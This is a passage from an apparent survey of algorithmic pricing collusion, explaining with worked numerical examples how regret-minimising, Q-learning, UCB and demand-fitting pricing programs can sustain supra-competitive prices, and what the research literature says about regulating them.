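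For a target of 3, both sellers can charge a higher price of 21 in one period out of eight and 3 in the rest. Each seller then earns 2.63 per period on average, compared with 1 under competition. The best single price in hindsight is about 18.2, which would have earned only 2.15 because it sells almost nothing when the rival charges 3. This case is extreme because buyers must buy from one of the sellers, so even a monopolist would want to raise its price without limit. In the standard logit market, where buyers can choose not to buy, Nisan and Zerah ran multiplicative weights and another common external-regret learner for a million periods, and both went to the competitive price.

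In the linear market, low external regret is enough to exclude high prices. Let x and y be the amounts by which the two sellers' prices exceed 1.5625 in some period. Seller 1 then earns x² − 0.4xy less than it would have earned by charging 1.5625, and seller 2 earns y² − 0.4xy less. These losses add up to at least 0.6(x² + y²) for any two prices. If neither seller has external regret in the long run, both prices must therefore be close to 1.5625 nearly all the time. Bichler and colleagues found the same result computationally for another linear market with nine prices.

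Even there, the guarantee can take a long time to exclude high prices. Hartline bounds Exp3's average external regret by 2.63h√(k ln k / n), where k is the number of prices, n is the number of periods, and profits lie between 0 and h. On a list of 21 prices from 0.5 to 2.5, the highest possible profit is 3.06. Two sellers that always charged 1.9 would each have a regret of only 0.072 per period, and the bound falls below that only after about 800,000 periods. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average Amazon price changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, 800,000 periods would take 15 years. Multiplicative weights, which uses the profit that every price would have earned, needs about 22,000 periods, or five months. Both figures are worst cases, and the simulated programs usually settled much sooner.

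### Domination-avoiding learners

The mean-based property excludes high prices, but multiplicative weights loses it if the learning rate declines over time, as it does in most versions meant to run indefinitely. Swap-regret learners never have it. Nisan and Zerah looked for a weaker property that would still exclude high prices.

A price is δ-dominated if some other price has done strictly better in at least a share 1 − δ of past periods. With δ = 0.01, that share is 99%. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any small share ε above zero, there is some δ above zero such that the learner uses δ-dominated prices in at most a share ε of periods in the long run. Such a learner can keep using a price that does poorly on average, as long as that price matches or beats each of the others in more than a negligible share of periods.

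In the logit pattern above, a price of 18.2 would have earned more than 21 in every period. A domination-avoiding learner therefore has to stop charging 21, but an external-regret learner can go on charging it one period in eight, because the definition of external regret doesn't involve comparing those two prices directly.

When all sellers use domination-avoiding learners, the share of periods in which they charge prices that repeated elimination would remove goes to zero. The proof follows the same cascade as before. Once the rival has almost stopped charging its worst prices, prices that made sense only against those start losing nearly every time, so the learner drops them too. For symmetric logit markets, Nisan and Zerah show that elimination removes every price more than two grid steps from the competitive one. On a list from 1.00 to 2.00 in steps of 0.05, with a competitive price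 of 1.473, the highest price that could survive is 1.55, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.17.

The class of domination-avoiding learners includes all mean-based learners, multiplicative weights with a declining learning rate, and all swap-regret learners. It also includes finite-context versions of these, which run a separate copy of the learner for each situation they distinguish. A program could keep one copy for every possible pair of last period's prices and still be domination-avoiding, so remembering the rival's last price is not enough to sustain collusion. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues fall outside the class because they also optimize for later profit, so they may set a price that earns less today.

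Under all-or-nothing demand, a guarantee that a learner avoids dominated prices is less effective at excluding high prices. Against a rival at 4, prices of 6 and 10 both earn nothing, so 6 beats 10 only half the time in the alternating pattern, and no other price on the list beats 10 more often. The pattern therefore contains no dominated price in Nisan and Zerah's sense, and a domination-avoiding learner could keep to it. A regulator who wants a single standard for all three kinds of demand would do better with the mean-based property or low swap regret.

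### When only one seller complies

So far both sellers have run programs with the required property. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, examines what happens when only one does. Seller 1 uses a learner with vanishing regret, of either kind, and seller 2 then looks for the pricing policy that earns it the most against that learner. The seller with the lower price makes the sale, costs are zero, and the buyer will pay up to 1.

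Seller 2 can keep prices high without threats or memory by drawing its price at random from the same distribution in every period. Seller 1's program then learns the best reply to that distribution. Suppose seller 2 draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. If seller 1 charges p, it undercuts seller 2 with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25. Seller 2 makes the sale when its draw is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

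Under a better distribution, seller 2's price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 up to 1. Seller 1 then expects to earn 0.37 from any price in that range, because a lower price wins more often but brings in proportionately less per sale. Since seller 1 gains nothing from pricing low, a tiny adjustment to the distribution is enough to make it settle just below 1. Seller 2 undercuts it in 63% of periods and also earns 0.37 on average. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, the figure Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found by numerical search.

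Seller 1 must also do well. Seller 2 can earn a good profit only if it often charges a high price, and seller 1 could then have earned a good profit by always charging some slightly lower price. As a learner without external regret, seller 1 must earn at least that much.

If seller 1's program has low swap regret, the two programs also form an equilibrium in the choice of algorithm, meaning that neither seller would gain noticeably by switching to another one. Seller 2's prices don't depend on what seller 1 does, so seller 1 can do no better than learn the best reply to them. Seller 2 would earn more for a while by always undercutting seller 1's price by a cent, but seller 1's program would soon learn to charge less. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved that no policy can beat the best fixed distribution against a swap-regret learner by more than a vanishing amount. Mean-based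 learners lack this protection. Hartline explains that in some games an opponent can exploit them further by changing its behaviour halfway through, because their averages are slow to reflect the change.

How much harm this does depends on how strongly the products compete. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend their result to logit demand, but only where buyers always buy and are very sensitive to price differences. In the linear market, seller 2 can raise prices and its own profit very little. Its best fixed price is 1.630, and seller 1 learns to respond with 1.576. The average price has a collusion index of 0.08, and seller 2's profit rises from 2.441 to 2.446.

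Researchers also disagree about whether to call this outcome collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to cover it, since both sellers are optimising and prices are still near the monopoly level. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion takes at least two complicit parties and seller 1 is behaving competitively, so he considers the prices non-competitive but not collusive. He adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulator like seller 2 from a naive seller that has never tried to optimise its prices, and concludes that regulation would have to cover both.

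Hartline's distinction seems right for assigning blame, but buyers pay the same either way. For the convergence theorems, it matters that the guarantee on seller 1's program does little to protect buyers without one on seller 2's. Seller 2 would fail a test for regret, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out, because with seller 1's price just below 1, it could have earned nearly 1 in every past period instead of 0.37. The test would have to use swap regret, though, because Maiti and colleagues show that one seller with low swap regret and another with low external regret can also sustain high prices.

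Maiti and colleagues prove that, with three or more sellers and all-or-nothing demand, the price falls to about cost if at least two sellers use swap-regret learners, because those two compete with each other whatever the others do. With only two sellers, both must use swap-regret learners. Neither has much reason to insist on this, since both earn more if seller 2 does not use one.

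## The experiments in which Q-learning keeps prices high

Regret guarantees compare a program's profit with what other prices would have earned against the same rival prices. They don't account for how a different price today could have changed the rival's price tomorrow. Q-learning can account for this because its table estimates later profit as well as today's. The main evidence that Q-learning programs learn to collude comes from experiments by Calvano and colleagues.

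### One update by hand

In symbols, the Q-learning update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here Q(s, a) is the table entry for charging price a in state s, π is the period's profit, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all the prices a′ the program could charge next. As before, α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor.

Take the standard logit market, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose both programs have been charging 1.78. Each earns 0.322 per period, so the entry for staying at 1.78 has settled at 0.322/(1 − 0.95), or about 6.45. The entry for cutting to 1.62 is 6.50 (an invented figure), so the program cuts. It earns 0.354, but the best entry in the next row is only 6.20, because the rival tends to respond with a low price. The entry for the cut becomes

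0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.46.

A second cut with the same result lowers the entry for cutting to 6.43. The entry for staying at 1.78 is now higher, so the program stops cutting, even though each cut raised its profit in the period it was made.

### The experiment of Calvano and colleagues

Calvano and colleagues let two such programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). The programs have no built-in model of demand or of each other. Each table starts with the values that would be correct if the rival priced at random forever.

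In period t, a program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry in its current row. The main experiment uses α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004. At that rate, 67% of prices are still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million. Random exploration alone updates each of the 3,375 entries about 20 times on average.

A session stops when neither program has changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods. Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions, and nearly all of them met the first condition. They took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how much the programs explored. With mid-range settings, the average was 850,000.

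The average profit gain in the main experiment was 85%, which is about what both sellers would get by charging 1.78. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and the average gain was always between 70% and 90%. In 28% of the main sessions the programs settled on the same price, and in another 37% they settled on two different prices. The rest ended in price cycles, most of which repeated every two periods.

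Profits could be high because each program had failed to find a more profitable reply to the other. To check, Calvano and colleagues held each program's final strategy fixed and calculated the rival's best reply to it. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing a best reply in the states they reached. On average, a program lost only 0.2% of its discounted profit by not playing a best reply. This matters for policy because a firm would have no reason to discard software this close to optimal, as it probably would if the software priced badly.

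### Patience, more sellers and unequal costs

If the programs are colluding, they should stop when the threat of future punishment can't deter price cuts. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell steadily as they lowered the discount factor, reaching 16% at δ = 0.35. That figure overstates the collusion, because the programs choose from a list of prices that doesn't include the exact competitive price, and two sellers charging the next price up would have a gain of 12%. Programs with no memory of past prices also had a gain only slightly above that level.

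The profit gain unexpectedly rose a little when the discount factor fell below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues think this happens because a lower discount factor also gives recent profits more weight in the table, which disrupts learning while the programs are exploring heavily.

Other changes to the market reduced the profit gain without removing it:

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
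|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

The results for more sellers probably understate what the programs could learn, because the exploration schedule stayed the same while the table grew to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and over 750,000 with four. With more exploration, three sellers reached a gain of nearly 75%. Early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, although some later ones found levels of collusion close to those of the programs.

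The programs still coordinated when the sellers had unequal costs, although economists usually expect this to make collusion harder, since the sellers must agree on how to divide the profit as well as on how high to price. Their coordination gave the less efficient seller a disproportionate share of the gain. The profit gain was lower because the lower-cost seller served too little of the market to maximize joint profit.

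### The forced price cut

To find out why neither program undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled, then forced one program for one period to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. The program then returned to its learned strategy. The rival followed its own learned strategy throughout.

After one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut had been. The program that had made the cut also priced low, just above its rival. A cut from 1.78 to 1.62 gains 0.031 in the first period. If both sellers then charge 1.54, each earns 0.252, which is 0.071 less than before the cut, so after two periods the cut has reduced the program's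 total profit. Forced cuts from 1.78 lowered the program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. Across all sessions, a cut to the price that maximizes profit for one period was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

Calvano and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment. Their best evidence is that after a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices even further before raising them again. A system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. They also found that average profit gains were higher at the learning and exploration rates where the rival responded more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76.

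The learned strategies were milder than those in most theories of collusion. The programs never learned the "grim trigger", in which a single price cut ends cooperation forever. That strategy could hardly last through training, because random exploration would soon trigger it. The programs learned to restore high prices after a disturbance, and in 92% of sessions they returned to their usual prices from all 225 states.

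### Taking turns, and seeing only the market price

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment, so in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices. The products are identical and cost nothing to make. The seller with the lower price, p, gets every customer, and total sales are 1 − p. There are seven possible prices between 0 and 1, and the monopoly price is 0.5. Each program conditions its price only on its rival's current price, so its table has 49 entries.

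Because each price stays in force for two periods, the update has to cover both. In place of the bracket in the usual formula, it uses

π(now) + δ π(next period) + δ² max Q(s′, a′),

where the second profit already reflects the rival's reply. Klein ran 1,000 sessions of 500,000 periods, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95. In 667 of them the programs ended up charging a supra-competitive price, and neither could have done better against the other's strategy. In 241 of these the price was exactly the monopoly price. When Klein forced a price cut in those 241 sessions, prices spiralled down for a few periods before recovering, and the program that had cut lost money overall. (With a finer list of prices, stable high prices mostly gave way to cycles.)

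Calvano and colleagues point out that taking turns may make it easier for sellers to coordinate, because each commits to its price while the other responds. But the programs in this setting need no record of their own past prices, so their tables are much smaller, which makes learning easier.

In both experiments, each program can see what its rival charges. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) removes this information. Its two sellers choose quantities, and the market price is total output subtracted from either 290 or 310, each equally likely. Each seller produces 100 units and earns 10,000 on average under competition, compared with 75 units and 11,250 under full collusion. The programs remember only the last market price.

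If both programs produce 75, the price is 140 when demand is low. It is also 140 if demand is high and the rival has secretly produced 95, so a program can't always tell cheating from weak demand. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way. The programs still learned to earn well above the competitive profit, though less than under full collusion, and their profits fell as monitoring got worse. A low market price, whether caused by the rival or by weak demand, set off a price war that was harshest at the start and then faded. Hiding rivals' individual choices from pricing software would therefore weaken this kind of collusion without reliably preventing it.

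### The speed objection

The usual objection to these experiments is that learning takes far too long. If prices changed every ten minutes, 850,000 periods of learning would take 16 years, and with hourly changes they would take 97 years. Costs, products and competitors would change many times before the programs settled.

*Artificial Collusion*, published in Management Science, argues that Q-learning takes so long to find collusive equilibria that they are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profit 100 periods ahead counts for only 0.6% of its value, so such a firm would not care what happens after 850,000 periods. A real firm that changes its prices every hour would have a discount factor much closer to 1, but both Calvano and colleagues and Klein found that Q-learning starts to fail when the discount factor gets very close to 1.

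Calvano and colleagues accept that the speed of learning is an open problem, but note that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle. A firm could also train its software in a simulated market before using it, and each training session takes a few seconds of computing time. This helps only if the simulation resembles the real market and rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, most of the coordination disappeared at first, although relearning took less than a tenth of the original time.

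A third reply is that newer algorithms may learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains that Q-learning is slow partly because it updates one entry at a time. Visiting all 3,375 entries 20 times each would take at least 67,500 periods. Collusion also can't develop while the rival is pricing at random, because a rival pricing at random doesn't punish price cuts, so the programs then need many more periods with little exploration.

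Frick tested a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same logit market. It uses one neural network to estimate the long-run value of any price in any state and another to choose prices. Each observation therefore changes the estimates for similar prices too, and the algorithm can explore more in situations where the best price is less certain. It maximises average profit per period, which avoids the problem with the discount factor.

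Frick froze the programs after about 50,000 periods, roughly one-seventeenth of the 850,000 that Q-learning needed. Even 50,000 periods would take nearly six years with hourly price changes, or just under one year with changes every ten minutes. Frick then forced one-period price cuts like those of Calvano and colleagues. In 36% of the tests the cut was unprofitable, and Frick counts these as cases where high prices are mutual best responses.

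The faster programs also colluded less. Over 100 runs the mean profit gain was about 30%, ranging from 10% to 60%, compared with about 40% for two sellers choosing prices at random. In 64% of tests the forced cut was profitable, though by no more than 1%. The test covers only one deviation, so passing it is weaker evidence than a full check for best replies. Frick shows that a program does not need a million periods to learn a response that makes undercutting unprofitable, but a firm that installed this software could not rely on getting that result.

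### How high prices can lock in

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the high prices by training 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market. The average collusion index was 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775 and is almost the same result as the 85% profit gain that Calvano and colleagues found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also reproduced the fall and recovery in prices after a forced price cut, but they dispute that this pattern is a punishment. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, maintain that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. In this debate, collusion is "spurious" when prices are high only because the programs have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

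Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that spurious collusion can happen even when Q-learning programs remember last period's prices. Suppose two programs in the linear market can charge only 1.5625 or 2.083, and every entry in their tables starts at zero. They use softmax exploration, which picks prices with higher entries more often. Both happen to charge 2.083 and each earns 2.60, so with α = 0.15 the entry for that price rises to 0.39, while the entry for 1.5625 stays at zero. Both are then more likely to charge 2.083 again, which would raise its entry further. If exploration ends before either program has tried the lower price in that state, both will charge 2.083 forever, without learning that a cut to 1.5625 would have earned 2.77 in the first period.

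Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of such a run of draws. In the two-price example, the chance that neither program ever tries the lower price is about 1 in 150 if they start in the state where both last charged 2.083 and choose each price with probability proportional to the exponential of its table entry. The same process can lock in the competitive price, so the outcome depends on which prices the programs happen to try.

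The proof does not imply that all learned high prices are spurious, since Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the finished tables produce strategies that punish price cuts, including the grim trigger. The simplest version of lock-in also cannot explain the results of Calvano and colleagues, whose programs tried every price in every state about 20 times on average. But most of those trials came early, when the rival was still pricing largely at random, so what a program learned then about undercutting may no longer have been true once the rival settled on a strategy.

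## High prices from linked estimation errors

Q-learning programs that stop testing other prices too early can get stuck at a high price by chance. But programs can also keep prices high while they continue testing and keep no record of past prices. A program with no memory cannot follow a strategy of retaliating against price cuts, because it holds only one profit estimate for each price. When two such programs compete, the errors in their estimates can become linked, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling.

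### One cycle in a two-price market

One of their examples is a market with identical products and no production costs. Each seller charges either 0.5 or 2. The number of units buyers purchase is 3 minus the lower price, and they buy from whichever seller is cheaper. If both sellers charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If one charges 0.5 and the other charges 2, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. A seller therefore earns more at the low price whatever its rival charges.

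Suppose both sellers use stateless Q-learning programs that ignore later profit. Each period, each program updates only its estimate for the price it charged, moving it 10% of the way towards the profit earned in this example. The table follows one cycle, starting from made-up estimates.

| Period | Prices charged (seller 1, seller 2) | Seller 1's estimates afterwards (low, high) | Seller 2's estimates afterwards (low, high) |
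|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.980, 1.000 | 0.920, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.5, 2 | 1.007, 1.000 | 0.920, 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.969, 1.000 | 0.891, 0.900 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 0.969, 1.000 | 0.891, 0.910 |

In period 1, seller 1 tries the low price as an experiment and earns enough to push its estimate for the low price above its estimate for the high one. Seller 2 sells nothing, so its estimate for the high price drops and it switches to the low price too. In period 2 both earn only 0.625, which lowers both sellers' estimates for the low price. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither seller charged it in that period. Those estimates are now the higher ones again, so both sellers return to the high price of 2 at the same time.

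The programs compare profits earned against different rival prices. A program's estimate for the high price comes mostly from periods when its rival also charged the high price, and its estimate for the low price comes largely from periods when both charged the low one. It therefore compares 1 with something closer to 0.625. It should compare 1 with 1.25 when its rival charges 2, and 0 with 0.625 when its rival charges 0.5. A program that charged 2 while its rival still charged 0.5 would earn nothing and lower its estimate for the high price, but this rarely happens if low-price spells are short and both sellers leave them together.

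### The smooth path and its switching points

To find out when such cycles last, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the noisy learning process with a smooth path, which they call a fluid approximation. They make updates n times as frequent and each update 1/n as large. As n grows, the estimates approach the solution of a differential equation. Suppose that the programs ignore later profit and pick a price at random in a share ε of periods. While both prefer the high price, each program's estimates follow

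dQ(high)/dt = α(1 − ε/2)[E(high) − Q(high)] and dQ(low)/dt = α(ε/2)[E(low) − Q(low)],

where Q is the estimate for a price, E is what that price earns on average against the rival's current behaviour, and α is the learning rate. With 10% exploration, the estimate for the high price learns at 95% of full speed and the estimate for the low price at 5%. When both programs prefer the low price, these speeds are reversed.

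The usual ODE argument requires the motion to change gradually as the estimates change, but this reversal makes it jump when one estimate overtakes the other. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore use Filippov's method for equations with jumps. The jumps occur on the boundary where the two estimates are equal. At some points on this boundary, the path crosses it. At others, the motion on each side points back towards the boundary, so the path slides along it, following a weighted average of the two motions. The path can come to rest where this average is zero, even though neither motion is zero. The weights there give the share of time the programs prefer each price. Such a resting point is the smooth version of the cycle in the table.

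Banchio and Mantegazza solve for this point in a game where two players can each put $2 into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. The cooperative resting point exists only if exploration is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 1.8, this threshold is 67%, while researchers typically use exploration rates of 10% or less. In the linear market, with the sellers restricted to prices of 1.5625 and 2.083, the same method gives a threshold of about 24%. At 10% exploration, programs at the resting point would prefer 2.083 about 93% of the time.

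Even below the threshold, some starting estimates lead to the competitive outcome. The proof also assumes that both programs start with the same estimates. Without that assumption, the paths are chaotic, but in simulations they still hover around similar values.

### Updating every price

Coupling occurs only when a program updates its estimates at different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza define a price's relative learning rate as its learning speed divided by the total for all prices, which gives 95% and 5% in the case above. They prove that a program with equal rates learns the dominant price, if there is one, provided that the other sellers keep trying all their prices. If every seller's program has equal rates and explores only a little, the programs also learn to avoid prices that repeated elimination would remove. Equal rates are sufficient to prevent coupling but not necessary, since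 enough exploration also ends it.

The practical way to equalise the rates is to update the estimate for every price in every period, using the profit that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the example above, both programs would then have lowered their estimates for the high price in period 2, because it would have earned nothing, and both would have stayed at the low price. Exp3's correction for rare draws has a similar effect on average.

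*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) tests how much this matters. Two sellers offer identical products at a cost of 2 per unit to a buyer willing to pay up to 10. Their programs choose from 100 prices, have no memory and ignore later profit. The programs' estimates of each price's profit start between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so they try many prices before settling. Because the available prices are spaced apart, either 2.03 or 2.13 can be the competitive price.

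| What the program updates | Median final price | Range over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | 8.34 | 5.06–10 |
| Every price, with its exact profit | 2.13 | 2.13 in every run |
| Other prices only where downward-sloping demand rules out the current estimate | 2.13 | 2.03–3.84 |

When the programs update only the profit estimate for the price they charged, they settle on a price once both happen to charge it and the profit from splitting the market exceeds their estimates for all other prices. At a price of 8.34, each seller earns 3.17. Undercutting slightly would earn about 6.2, but the estimates for lower prices are out of date. Many of them fell in periods when the rival charged even less and the program sold nothing.

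Exact updating requires the rival's price and a model of demand, which a seller may not have. The version in the last row needs only the seller's own sales and cost. If a program sells one unit at a price of 5, it could have sold at most one at 6, so it lowers any estimate above 4 for that price. This removed most of the markup, and prices settled within 500 periods instead of 4,600. A marketplace could also supply the missing information. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that Google already tells bidders in its display-advertising auctions the minimum bid that would have won.

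### Programs that fall into step

In the cases above, the sellers' experiments can be independent, and only their estimates are linked. With upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, the experiments can coincide too. UCB adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the average profit of a price used n times by period t, and it chooses prices without any randomness except in breaking ties.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that two UCB sellers with two prices and no noise in demand end up charging the high price in nearly every period. Each program tries both prices once in the first two periods. In the linear market, if they start with the same price, each records 2.60 for the high price and 2.44 for the low one. If they start with different prices, each records 2.17 for the high price and 2.77 for the low one. In both cases, the programs have identical records after period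 2, so they charge the same price as each other in every later period. After a matched start, they would use the low price in about 1,000 of the first million periods.

Random errors in profit can weaken the link between the two programs' records. Hansen and colleagues simulated a linear market with 91 prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. After two million periods, the median price was 0.47 with errors of up to 10 in either direction, 0.64 with errors of up to 1, and 0.75 with errors of up to 0.1. Each seller's monopoly profit is 0.19, so even errors of up to about five times that profit left prices well above the competitive level. Random exploration brought prices much closer to that level. When both programs charged the price with the highest average profit but picked a random price in 1% of periods, the median was 0.41 or 0.42 at every error size tested.

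Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extend the theorem to any pair of identical deterministic learners whose choices depend only on how often they have used each price and what it earned in total. They measure synchronicity, the share of a seller's periods at a given price in which the rival charged the same price. In the linear market with two prices, the high price has the better average only if

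0.727 × (synchronicity at the high price) + 0.545 × (synchronicity at the low price) > 1.

If the two shares are equal, each must exceed 79%. If the sellers choose independently, the shares add up to 1 in the long run, so the condition can never hold. Douglas and colleagues show that this is true of every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the condition requires some positive correlation between the sellers' prices.

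Two UCB programs can both come to prefer the high price even if they have different settings or start at different times. Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 games between programs with different exploration settings, and 41% ended this way. When the settings were the same but one program started up to 99 periods earlier, 38% did. These results fit a general weakness of deterministic learners. Hartline shows that any such learner can have regret that never shrinks, because an opponent who can predict its next choice can always make that choice a bad one.

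Reducing random exploration over time gives mixed results. If both programs test prices at random for a fixed time and then commit to the better one, the chance of ending at the high price falls exponentially with the length of the test. By Douglas and colleagues' approximation, that chance is below 0.1% after 50 periods in the linear market. If exploration instead fades gradually, slowing the fade does not reliably make high prices less likely, and they can be the usual result when the programs earn much more by both pricing high than by both pricing low.

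Douglas and colleagues also prove that programs with a constant exploration rate, however small, always end up preferring the low price. Their result differs from Banchio and Mantegazza's because the programs average their profits differently. In Douglas and colleagues' model, programs take a plain average of all past profits at each price. A price charged a tenth as often has a tenth as many observations, so each new one moves its estimate ten times as far, which makes up for the less frequent updates. Under a fixed learning rate, a new observation has the same weight however rarely the program uses the price. An auditor who knew only the exploration rate therefore could not tell which result applied.

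### Would a competent firm correct the mistake?

These high prices come from errors that one might expect a competent firm to fix. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, note that even a simple shopkeeper who sees what sells at one price can infer something about demand at others. They expect real software to use such information at least partly. Fixing the errors would probably require this, since random experiments lowered prices only slightly in their simulations. Adding competitors lowered prices more, and with five sellers prices ended near the competitive level.

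Buyers lose from the error, while the firms gain. In the linear market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs buyers 1.46 per period. The two sellers together gain 0.33, and the rest is the value of sales that no longer happen. In the simulations of Hansen and colleagues with the least noise, each seller earned about 81% of the most it could have earned against its rival's current price, but about a third more than it would have earned under competition.

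Suppose both sellers in the linear market are coupled at 2.083, and seller 1 installs a program that correctly updates its estimates for both prices. Seller 1 then cuts its price to 1.5625 and gains 0.16 per period. Seller 2's estimate for the high price starts to fall from about 2.60 towards 2.17. With a learning rate of 0.1, it drops below 2.44 within five periods, and seller 2 cuts its price too. From then on, seller 1 earns 0.16 less per period than before it fixed its software. If seller 1 values all periods equally, the correction is profitable only if seller 2 keeps the high price for more than half of the periods seller 1 considers. Seller 2's ordinary learning thus deters the correction much as a punishment would, although its program has no punishment strategy.

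*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) models a version of this choice. Two owners each set the exploration rate of a memoryless Q-learning program and receive its long-run average profit. In every equilibrium where neither owner randomizes over rates, both earn more than the competitive profit.

The proof depends on what happens when an owner turns exploration off. If the rival's program explores, both programs' estimates come to favor the competitive price, but the rival's program sometimes tries higher prices, which raises the profit of the owner that does not explore. If neither program explores, some starting estimates lock both into high prices, and the expected profit is again above the competitive level. Either owner can therefore secure more than the competitive profit by turning exploration off, so neither would choose a setting that earns less.

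In simulations of a logit market, Conjeaud also found an equilibrium in which both owners have their programs explore more than would maximise joint profit. A program that explores more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it can exploit its rival until the rival's estimates catch up. This competition to explore lowers prices somewhat, but an owner whose program explores too much ends the high-price phases altogether and earns less.

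Conjeaud cites proofs by Dolgopolov and by Xu and Zhao that such programs end up competing if exploration becomes vanishingly rare and they have unlimited time. A firm may never reach that limit. A more practical problem with Conjeaud's model is that owners can change only the exploration rate and cannot switch to updating every price, the correction Asker and colleagues expect firms to make. The linear example suggests that a firm would gain little from switching against a rival that learns quickly, but would gain 0.16 in every period against a rival that kept its price fixed at 2.083.

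## Demand models that leave out the rival's price

A program that fits a demand curve uses every sale to estimate its earnings at every price, so it avoids the stale estimates that can keep memoryless Q-learning programs at a high price. Baek, Farias and Wu say in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) that many firms set prices this way and often leave rivals' prices out of the curve. Leaving them out can also lead to high prices, and researchers disagree about whether price experiments prevent this.

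### How the omission flattens the curve

Suppose both sellers in the linear market test prices slightly above and below a common price p. When seller 1's price is higher by 1, seller 2's is higher by b on average. Raising seller 1's price by 1 reduces its sales by 1 unit, but the accompanying change of b in seller 2's price adds 0.4b units. If seller 1 regresses its sales on its own price alone, it finds a slope of −(1 − 0.4b) instead of −1. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When b is positive, buyers appear less sensitive to price than they are.

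With both prices at p, each seller sells 2.5 − 0.6p units. A line through that point with slope −(1 − 0.4b) has its revenue peak at p only if

2.5 − 0.6p = (1 − 0.4b)p, which gives p = 2.5/(1.6 − 0.4b).

At this price neither seller has a reason to change, because its own data appear to confirm that the price is right.

| b | Fitted slope | Self-consistent price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
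| −1 | −1.4 | 1.25 | −0.60 |
| 0 | −1 | 1.5625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.786 | 0.43 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.083 | 1 |

If b is 0.5 and both sellers start at the competitive price, the best price according to their fitted lines is 1.758. It rises to 1.782 after the next round of data and soon settles at 1.786. If b is 1, each seller fits the demand it would face if both prices always moved together, so its best price according to the fitted line is the monopoly price.

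A gradient learner that estimates its slope by the coin-toss method can make the same mistake. If the two sellers' coins agree 75% of the time, their correlation is 0.5. At the competitive price the true slope is zero, but the average estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.5625 = 0.31, so both sellers raise their prices. The average estimate doesn't reach zero until the price is 1.786. When both sellers' tests vary equally, b is the correlation between them, and the price formula is the same as for the fitted curve.

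### Where correlated tests come from

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, prove that sellers who fit local demand curves in this way converge to the price that the bias implies, provided demand responds strongly enough to a seller's own price. They link the result to the conjectural-variations equilibrium, in which each seller sets its price on the assumption that rivals' prices will move with it by some fixed amount. Economists have long objected that this assumption has no clear source. In Light and Wang's model, it comes from the correlation between the sellers' experiments, and the sellers need not know they have rivals.

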